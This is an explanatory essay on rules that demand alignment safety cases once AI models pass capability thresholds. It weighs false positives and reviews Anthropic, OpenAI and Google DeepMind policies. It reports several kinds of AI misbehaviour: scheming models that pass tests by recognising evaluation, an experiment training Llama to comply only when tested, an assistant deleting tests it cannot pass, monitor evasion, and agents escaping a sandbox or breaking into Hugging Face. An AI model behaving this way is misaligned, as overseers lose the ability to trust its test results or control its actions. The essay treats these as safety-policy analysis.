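# Costs and false positives of requiring alignment assurance on the basis of AI capability alone

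## What does it mean to require proof of alignment because a model is capable?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would not accept. Examples include a coding assistant that deletes the tests it cannot pass and a system with plans of its own. Developers look for misalignment mostly by giving a model chances to lie, cheat or resist correction and recording what it does. They measure what the model is able to do separately. Some safety rules require a developer to argue that a model is safely aligned once it is capable enough, whether or not anyone has seen it misbehave. Whether that requirement is worthwhile depends largely on how much anyone can infer from a clean record when the model may know it is being tested.

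### One model under two rules

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and finds that it can automate AI research. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines this ability in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The threshold is met if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without AI's help, and automation is a plausible cause. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a year at the doubled rate brings about an 81-fold gain. Both conditions concern the models' skill and the pace of progress, not how the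 models behave.

Now suppose the model passes every alignment test. It ignores the openings to cheat that testers leave, and it reports its own mistakes. Staff who review its work inside the company find nothing odd.

Under an evidence-based trigger, stricter requirements begin only after someone finds signs of misalignment, so this developer may go ahead with the same testing and monitoring as before. Such a rule needs a list of what counts as a sign, and the research literature has candidates. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), among other properties.

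Under a capability-only trigger, the requirement begins when the model passes the threshold, and clean test results do not lift it. The developer must make a positive argument that the model is safe. Test results can support that argument, but finding no problems may fall well short of it. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole provide a strong argument that models have not picked up dangerous goals in training or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The argument should allow for the chance that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Until the developer has the required argument, it may be unable to release the model, use it internally, or train it further, depending on the rule.

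### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which new safety requirements begin to apply. It is one of three easily confused kinds of threshold that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check that number, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a weak measure of how dangerous a model is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and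 overwhelm evaluators with large, benign ones.

A risk threshold, at the other end, directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation regulators set one when they allow a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capability falls in between, since it is closer to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for safety measures, and risk estimates as a guide to setting the capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent evaluator of AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, in line with the recommendation on capability.

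Most of those thresholds deal with misuse, where the link from ability to danger is fairly short. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the danger then depends on whether people who want one can get access to the model. With misalignment, it depends on the model's own disposition to do harm. A threshold based on ability alone omits this disposition, which is what an alignment requirement is about. Regulators can include it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, defines risk tiers by capabilities and lets companies add propensities, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it could do.

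### Scheming and the safety case

The kind of misalignment that gives capability-only triggers their point is scheming, in which a model hides its aims and behaves well so as to gain trust or avoid correction. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk into three factors:

P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe follows, if it does)

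The risk from scheming can be treated as the product of three factors, which are the probability that a model can scheme, the probability that it does so if it can, and the damage that would result. Its proponents doubted that anyone could estimate these factors reliably, but offered the breakdown as a way to organize the reasoning, which it does well. A capability threshold helps estimate the first factor, and also the third, since a weak model can do little damage. Alignment tests help estimate the second. Even when a model is certainly able to scheme, the risk can be tiny if such models almost never do, and it can also be large without anyone having noticed. Most of the disagreement over capability-only triggers is about how likely capable models are to scheme and whether anyone can measure that.

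A strict rule usually requires the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured, auditable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Balesni and colleagues sketched three main forms this argument could take. The developer might show that the model is unable to scheme, that it could do no serious harm if it tried, or that the controls around it would hold even if it tried to subvert them. Evidence that the model is aligned would add support. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of what such an argument looks like. It rests on eight claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four further claims support that one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the models received, and the results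 of the alignment assessment.

The "stated use" can be internal. A model that does AI research, for example, could corrupt the training of its successor before any customer has used it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of the alignment literature, that its safety cases have focused on deployment when they should cover a system's whole life.

### How bad a case the argument must cover

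A safety case can offer typical-case or worst-case assurance. Typical-case assurance shows that a model behaves acceptably in the situations it will usually meet, assuming that its behaviour in tests is representative. Worst-case alignment assurance shows either that the model is not misaligned in the way hardest to detect, or that it would not cause catastrophe even if it were. "Proof of alignment" is a slightly loose name for this second standard, because a developer that cannot vouch for a model's aims might still meet it with strong enough controls.

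Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) helps clarify when the harsher standard makes sense by separating two reasons for pessimism that researchers often confuse. One is that something is working against you, in which case a small gap in your defences is about as bad as a large one, because a skilled adversary will find it. The other is that bad outcomes are common among the possibilities, in which case the risk depends on how common they are. Shlegeris applied both to AI training. A misaligned model would work against its overseers, so closing only some of its routes past them achieves very little. But the training procedure is not optimized to produce such a model, so if half the models it might produce were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

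If the model in the example is a schemer, worst-case assurance is appropriate, but the chance that it is one depends on how common schemers are among such models. A rule that requires worst-case assurance on the basis of capability alone ignores that frequency and treats every model above the threshold as a possible adversary. Its supporters think this is prudent because so little is known about the frequency. Its critics think the frequency should decide whether to require the assurance.

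### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule of this kind creates four possible cases, because the rule either applies to a model or does not, and the model either would or would not cause a catastrophe if exempt from the rule.

| | Requirement applied | Requirement not applied |
|---|---|---|
| **Model would cause a catastrophe without the requirement** | Justified requirement | False negative |
| **Model would cause no catastrophe without the requirement** | False positive | Justified release |

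A false positive occurs when the requirement applies to a model that would have caused no catastrophe without it. A false negative occurs when a dangerously misaligned model goes ahead because no requirement was triggered. The table's rows separate models by whether they would cause a catastrophe without the requirement, not by whether they are aligned, so a misaligned model that is too weak or too well guarded to do great damage belongs in the lower row. A model in the upper left cell could still cause a catastrophe if a reviewer accepted a bad safety case for it, but that would be a failure of the requirement rather than of the trigger.

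Under the capability-only trigger, the developer must prove that the model with the clean record is aligned. This requirement is justified if the model is dangerous and a false positive if it is harmless. The evidence-based trigger allows the model's release, which is justified if the model is harmless and a false negative if it is dangerous. Under either rule, the developer does not know whether the decision was an error. A false negative may eventually become apparent through serious harm, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model that was never released was harmless or dangerous. Any count of false positives is therefore partly guesswork. A count also would not show how much burden they impose, since one may mean three weeks of paperwork and another may mean that nobody ever gets to use the model.

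### The dispute over behaviour

Good behaviour in tests is not enough to prove alignment, because a capable schemer could pass them. It would have every incentive to look aligned under evaluation and wait until detection was unlikely. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this argument. If two hypotheses about a model's true alignment give the same probabilities for all the data a test could yield, no analysis of those data can separate them. A model that behaves well everywhere and a model that behaves well only under test can be such a pair, provided the second can detect some sign of the test. In a small demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a version of Meta's Llama model to comply fully when the signs of evaluation were explicit and to diverge when they were not. The result depends on the model recognising tests, which the *International AI Safety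 Report 2026*, an expert review with nominees from over 30 countries, describes as increasingly common. Tests still catch plenty of bad behaviour, but they cannot alone certify its absence elsewhere. Recognising a test and planning around it take ability, so a clean record is weakest as evidence for the most capable models, which are the ones that worry people most.

Opponents object that such a rule treats safe and unsafe models alike. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), loss of control requires a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and evasion of monitoring together, so a trigger based only on capability cannot distinguish a model that meets all three conditions from one that is merely capable. Koessler and colleagues similarly warned that companies which ignore likelihood may end up with "overly restrictive" thresholds.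 For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Even Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, written by people who worry a good deal about scheming, predicts that capability tests for whether a model could plausibly be badly misaligned will come up positive before most of the risk has arrived. The objection is strongest if someone can measure motives well enough to tell safe models from unsafe ones, which is not possible according to the argument from scheming.

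### What is at stake in each error

False positives can cause four kinds of harm. If no developer can meet the standard of proof, a temporary hold becomes a ban. While the model is held back, people go without the medicines, research and everyday help it would have provided. Users, investment or technical leadership may also move to a developer that does not wait, which is called displacement. Anthropic gives this concern as a reason for not committing alone to its industry-wide recommendations. Displacement also affects how much a hold improves safety, because holding back one model removes only its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of other developers' models. Finally, if developers and officials keep preparing for a misalignment that never appears, they may lose credibility.

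The one harm on the other side is the catastrophe that a misaligned model might cause while everyone waits for evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The evidence so far is thin. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the harm. They did not take it as a reason for inaction, since the harm could be irreversible and the evidence can still improve. But they doubted that the evidence can improve for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible experimenter could run a realistic test.

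## Which rules have been triggered by capability alone, and what did they demand?

Anthropic wrote the clearest rule so far that requires alignment assurance on the basis of capability alone, and the company has since triggered that rule. It set its first threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and announced in November 2026 that it had met the current version. Between those dates, it changed what the threshold required. In 2024 it expected to have to make a strong argument about its models' goals, but by 2026 its firm obligations were mostly to publish its reasoning and let outsiders criticise it.

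### The 2024 rule

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly the ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Version 2.0 changed this threshold to a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for them. If a model had reached the threshold under the first version, Anthropic would have had to apply safeguards that it soon considered unnecessary.

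In the same version, Anthropic (2024) added the threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Crossing it would require at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects models from theft by most attackers short of a state that targets the company specifically. Anthropic expected that standard alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Anthropic also expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals.

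Anthropic worded the requirement for an affirmative case tentatively, and promised to specify it in more detail once its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. But the requirement to make an argument about alignment was already triggered by capability alone.

The rule could also reach models below the threshold. To keep a model exempt, Anthropic had to show that it was far enough below. The company had to map the ways such a model could cause harm, run tests that gave strong evidence the skills were missing, try hard to draw those skills out, and forecast how much further training might add. If it could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic could therefore meet its burden by first showing that the model was not capable enough to worry about or, failing that, by showing that it was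 safe anyway. The first becomes harder to show as models improve, even if they never cross the threshold.

Failing both could have stopped work on the model altogether, because Anthropic was then committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards.

In a March 2025 amendment, the company split the threshold into one for automating entry-level research, which it labelled AI R&D-4, and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In a May amendment, it explained that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, and did not depend on anyone stealing them. AI R&D-4 was therefore an alignment threshold in substance, although the test for crossing it measured only research skill.

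### A case published without a crossing

The test became hard to apply within a year. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The remaining judgements were more subjective than the company liked.

Anthropic published a sabotage risk report anyway, because it had promised at the launch of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report served as the affirmative case, which was supposed to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

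The promise replaced the difficult question of whether a model could do everything an entry-level researcher does with the easier question of whether it clearly beats its predecessor. The easier trigger catches more models, some of them harmless, because a company that keeps improving its products will keep meeting it. But in February, meeting it only required Anthropic to produce a report, and Opus 4.6 did not have to wait for the company to settle the threshold question. A rule that requires so little can tolerate many false positives.

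### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under the old one, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the industry, of which Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's reason for the separation was that a lone developer's restraint might leave the field to less careful ones. Critics saw the change as a broken promise.

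The form of the requirement also changed. Earlier versions listed controls for each level of danger. Anthropic had come to find such lists too rigid for future models, so the new recommendations describe the argument a developer should be able to make, without prescribing particular safeguards. This avoids requiring a safeguard that turns out to be useless, but it gives a great deal of discretion to whoever judges the argument. Inside Anthropic, the judges are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. For the industry, the company would prefer third parties.

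Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps this structure and has two thresholds that bear on alignment. The one for misaligned AI systems depends on how a system is deployed as well as what it can do. It covers systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate capacity to act autonomously and by subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

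The same model can therefore be above this threshold in one deployment and below it in another. A copy that writes training code inside an AI company might qualify, because it could tamper with its successor or with the evidence about its own safety, while a copy that sorts invoices for a furniture shop would not. A developer can also bring a system back below the threshold by removing some of its access, which is impossible under a rule based only on the model. The threshold is still far from an evidence-based trigger, since it applies even to a system that has never done anything wrong.

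The argument a developer should make also depends on the level of risk. While the risk is only plausible, Anthropic thinks the argument can be simple and rely on the model's limitations. As the risk grows, the argument would probably combine restrictions and code review, monitoring, tests of whether the model could sabotage anything unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. It does commit to reporting its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk.

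The other threshold, for automated research, is much closer to capability-only because it does not depend on access or reliance. A developer can meet it if its models could replace its research staff or if AI progress reaches double the normal rate.

"Double the normal rate" has been hard to measure, and Anthropic has rewritten the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the rate referred to the progress of AI capabilities, since readers could have taken the original wording to mean researchers' productivity. In July it considered a case in which progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools doubled it back to the usual pace. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might well continue as it was and never accelerate. The decision is defensible, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.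 It also shows that whether a capability trigger applies can depend heavily on a definition, even when the facts about the model stay the same.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic reported that it had met this threshold on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering. It based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects.

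A trigger of this kind responds to a forecast of ability, and ability is only one part of the danger. It lets the developer prepare before the capable model exists, when changing course is easiest. If the forecast is wrong, though, the requirements will have applied because of an ability that no model had.

The most definite consequence under version 3.4 is external review. Models above the research threshold count as "highly capable". If the public version of a risk report on such a model omits information readers need to judge its conclusions, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publicly disagree with the company's reasoning but have no power to stop a model.

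Anthropic can be required to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. It must then hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already make such an argument. It must then match their standard, and wait if it falls short.

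This leaves out the situation Anthropic worries about most, in which a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. In that case, the company can decide for itself what to do. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to. If it goes ahead largely because others would pose the same risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then both approve the risk report.

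Anthropic did slow down that month. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and the quality of its alignment. He described the delay as proactive and not a response to a particular security incident. He did not attribute it to the determination three weeks earlier, and the policy requires a delay only in the two situations above.

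The second step was a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. As a first experiment with a speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones.

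This two-week wait is about as pure a capability trigger as a developer could write. It applies to every model that is better than earlier ones, and no test result shortens it. It gives staff time to examine the model before it can influence its successors, but it doesn't require them to prove anything. Because the wait ends regardless of what they have established, it can't become a permanent ban, as a proof requirement would if its standard were impossible to meet.

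The 14-day wait may also be too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called it wholly inadequate and asked readers to suppose that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six waits would total 84 days, which is little time to solve alignment but could be enough to notice that something had gone badly wrong. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

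### OpenAI's pauses and training guidelines

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced similar rules in August 2026. They strengthened safeguards in three areas: the security of research environments, alignment research and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before, and there was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents these as separate developments, so the response had both an evidence-based trigger and a capability trigger. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence about Astra would have been enough by itself.

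Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it was supposed to work. This pause belongs with the evidence-based triggers because it was a reaction to behaviour, although it applied only to the most capable models.

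At the end of that month, OpenAI published guidelines that apply even without an incident. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

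The trigger here is a run's position at the frontier, with no numerical threshold. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described what the developer must then do. The documentation has to cover three layers of protection:

- In alignment training, staff and automated tools look for flawed exercises that would reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
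- For containment, the company secures both the sandbox and the research systems that host it, attacks them itself to find weaknesses, and keeps records that nobody can alter.
- Live monitoring has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably and send urgent alerts to staff, who must acknowledge them within a set time.

A colleague who did not help write the safety case then looks for flaws in it, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run also answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

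Approval is provisional. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The company must also be ready to pause every run that relies on a safety case if someone discovers a flaw that could undermine it, such as a new security hole. After a serious incident, the company must investigate how the behaviour arose and publish what it learned.

So OpenAI combined the two kinds of trigger. Every frontier run requires an argument and a review, while the automatic stops apply only after a warning sign. This limits the burden on harmless models, as long as reviewers do not demand more certainty than anyone can provide. But a model that could evade the monitors would trigger none of the later stops, so safety would depend entirely on the opening argument. The guidelines are internal, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

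### Limits that rise with safeguards

OpenAI has also wanted rules that cover its competitors. In September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would seek mandatory national safety regulation based on capability. On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that the leading developers agree on shared limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

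*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the proposal's two principles in full. The first would set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

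To place models on a common scale, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better predictors score lower, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for the measure on the ground that modern AI systems mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki published some of OpenAI's own figures as a start.

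Perplexity doesn't measure a model's goals or how it behaves when it has a choice. But Constantin reported that OpenAI thinks the first threshold should also depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers could then measure models by perplexity and use monitorability to decide where to set the threshold. For example, they might plant misbehaviour in models of increasing ability and find the point at which their monitors begin to miss it.

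Monitorability is a weaker claim to prove than alignment, because a developer that can reliably see and stop what a model is doing does not have to establish the model's real aims. The standard would also get easier to meet as monitoring improved, so a model held back this year might pass unchanged next year. But the standard is useless if a model can appear well monitored while acting unseen, so the developer would need to show that this has not happened.

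OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for ignoring the rule. Downes dismissed the plan as an elaborate way of proposing no limits at all. That is a fair description of its current effect, since developers cannot breach a limit that has not been set. The design has more substance, because it ties a capability trigger to evidence that developers could plausibly provide.

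### Google DeepMind's reviews and the proposed ban

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case review before external launch, in which the company analyses how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For advanced levels of AI research ability, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. It cited misalignment as one reason, since such models might act without direction and would probably help to build other models. Capability triggers the review here too, but the review covers the risk that remains after safeguards, so a developer with good controls can pass it.

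The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be much harsher. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason magazine's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

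On that description, the Act would ban some systems for what they are, even if there were evidence that they were aligned, whereas the companies' rules let a developer proceed if it makes a good enough argument. The list of precursors therefore matters a great deal. Reason's headline expresses the fear that the list already includes existing products. If it does, the ban would apply to models whose record in use anyone can examine. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

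| Who sets the rule | What triggers it | What the developer must show | What happens on failure | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | Automating entry-level AI research or dramatically speeding up scaling, or failure to rule these out | Strong security and, as the company expected, an affirmative case about misaligned goals | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A company commitment, replaced in February 2026 |
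| Anthropic, version 3.4, misaligned systems | Capacity for sabotage, together with heavy reliance and extensive access | A strong argument that the system will not commit catastrophic sabotage | No set consequence | A recommendation to the industry; Anthropic commits itself to reporting |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, automated research | Ability to replace all research staff at competitive cost, or doubled AI progress, observed or expected | A risk report, with external review if heavily redacted; a strong safety argument in two competitive situations | Delay, in those two situations only | A voluntary company policy |
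| Anthropic, waiting period | A new model that advances the frontier | Nothing | No test to fail; the wait ends after 14 days | A voluntary experiment |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | A frontier reinforcement learning run | Safety documentation on training, containment and monitoring | Any senior reviewer can veto the run | Internal guidelines, still being put into practice in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, shared limits | Successive capability thresholds, possibly measured by perplexity | Sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor models | Unspecified | A proposal |
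| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | A critical capability level | A safety case that risks are manageable | Launch waits for an adequate case | A voluntary company policy |
| US Congress, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or listed precursor traits | No safety argument would lift an outright ban | The system would be illegal | Only if enacted |

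## How many capable models would be held back without need?

If dangerous misalignment is rare, a capability-only trigger would needlessly hold back nearly every model above the threshold. A false positive can occur because the developer or regulator overestimates a model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or because a model is capable enough but not dangerously misaligned. Better capability tests would reduce only the first kind of error, because the rule does not take alignment into account.

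### Twenty models over the line

If 20 models pass a threshold and only one of them would cause a catastrophe without the requirement, applying the requirement to all 20 holds back 19 without need. Some of those 19 may be held back only until a review is finished, and others may be held back permanently.

In this example, 95% of the models under the requirement are false positives. The rule also catches 100% of the harmless models above the line, since nothing about their behaviour can exempt them. A capability threshold is good at separating strong models from weak ones, but it does not separate safe strong models from dangerous ones. Counting weak models lowers the share of harmless models caught. If another 980 models fall below the threshold, all harmless, the rule catches 19 of 999 harmless models, or about 2%. Critics and defenders of such rules can therefore both quote accurate error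 rates.

An evidence-based trigger is meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. If 20 models met a capability threshold and one was dangerous, a trigger based on capability alone would hold back all 20, including 19 harmless ones. Alignment tests that flag a dangerous model half the time and a harmless one a tenth of the time would hold back only about two harmless models, but would have an even chance of missing the dangerous one. These figures are invented, and the real detection rate could be much lower if the model recognises that it is being tested.

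### Perplexity as a measure of ability

Whether a model's ability is overestimated depends on the measure used. In its proposal for shared limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

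A small change in loss can go with a very large change in ability. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting more transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Anyone who set a limit there today would be guessing which abilities it would hold back.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss describes only the raw model, without whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards, such as skill at solving science problems and writing code.

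OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The gap opened after pretraining. If regulators set a limit at that loss to catch models as able as o1, they would also catch GPT-4o, which would be a false positive, and they could not move the limit to exempt GPT-4o without also exempting o1.

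Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later training and the shift to models that reason at length. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. This is close to Pachocki's proposal, which would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements".

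In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the drift in open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A fixed limit that catches many harmless weak models this year would catch fewer of them in three years, because models at that perplexity would be stronger, and by then the limit might allow some dangerous ones.

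Comparing loss across developers is harder still, because loss is averaged per token and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total −ln p of 80. The loss is 0.80 if one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and 0.64 if the other splits it into 125, although both models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. A model could therefore be a false positive only because of how its developer splits text.

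Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but each company also measures loss on its own private code. A developer that wanted to avoid a limit could choose text that its models predict poorly. It could also stop advancing pretraining and put its effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects developers to do if only pretraining is capped. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". The cap would then hold back models that predict text well but have had little further training, while encouraging the reliance on reinforcement learning that worries Kaplan more.

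Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, at least measure the finished model, but they stop distinguishing between strong models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores cannot go much above 93% without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A threshold of 90% on that exam would put models of very different strength in the same class.

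Even a new benchmark mostly just ranks models. A higher score suggests a better model, but the Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. A regulator who can't tell from the score how far a model is from a dangerous ability will want to set the threshold well below that ability, and the wider this margin is, the more harmless models are held back.

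### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

Anthropic had to decide what to do with a model inside such a margin when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections as a precaution. These combined stronger security against theft of the model with measures to block a narrow range of weapons-related requests.

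The safeguards dealt with misuse, so the case is only an analogy for alignment requirements. It is still a documented decision to risk a false positive, though one that would have caused fairly little disruption, since the protections were ready and customers got the model anyway. A developer that is unsure whether its model has crossed an alignment threshold has no ready-made protections to apply. If the rule calls for worst-case assurance, a company that follows it as a precaution must produce an argument it may not have.

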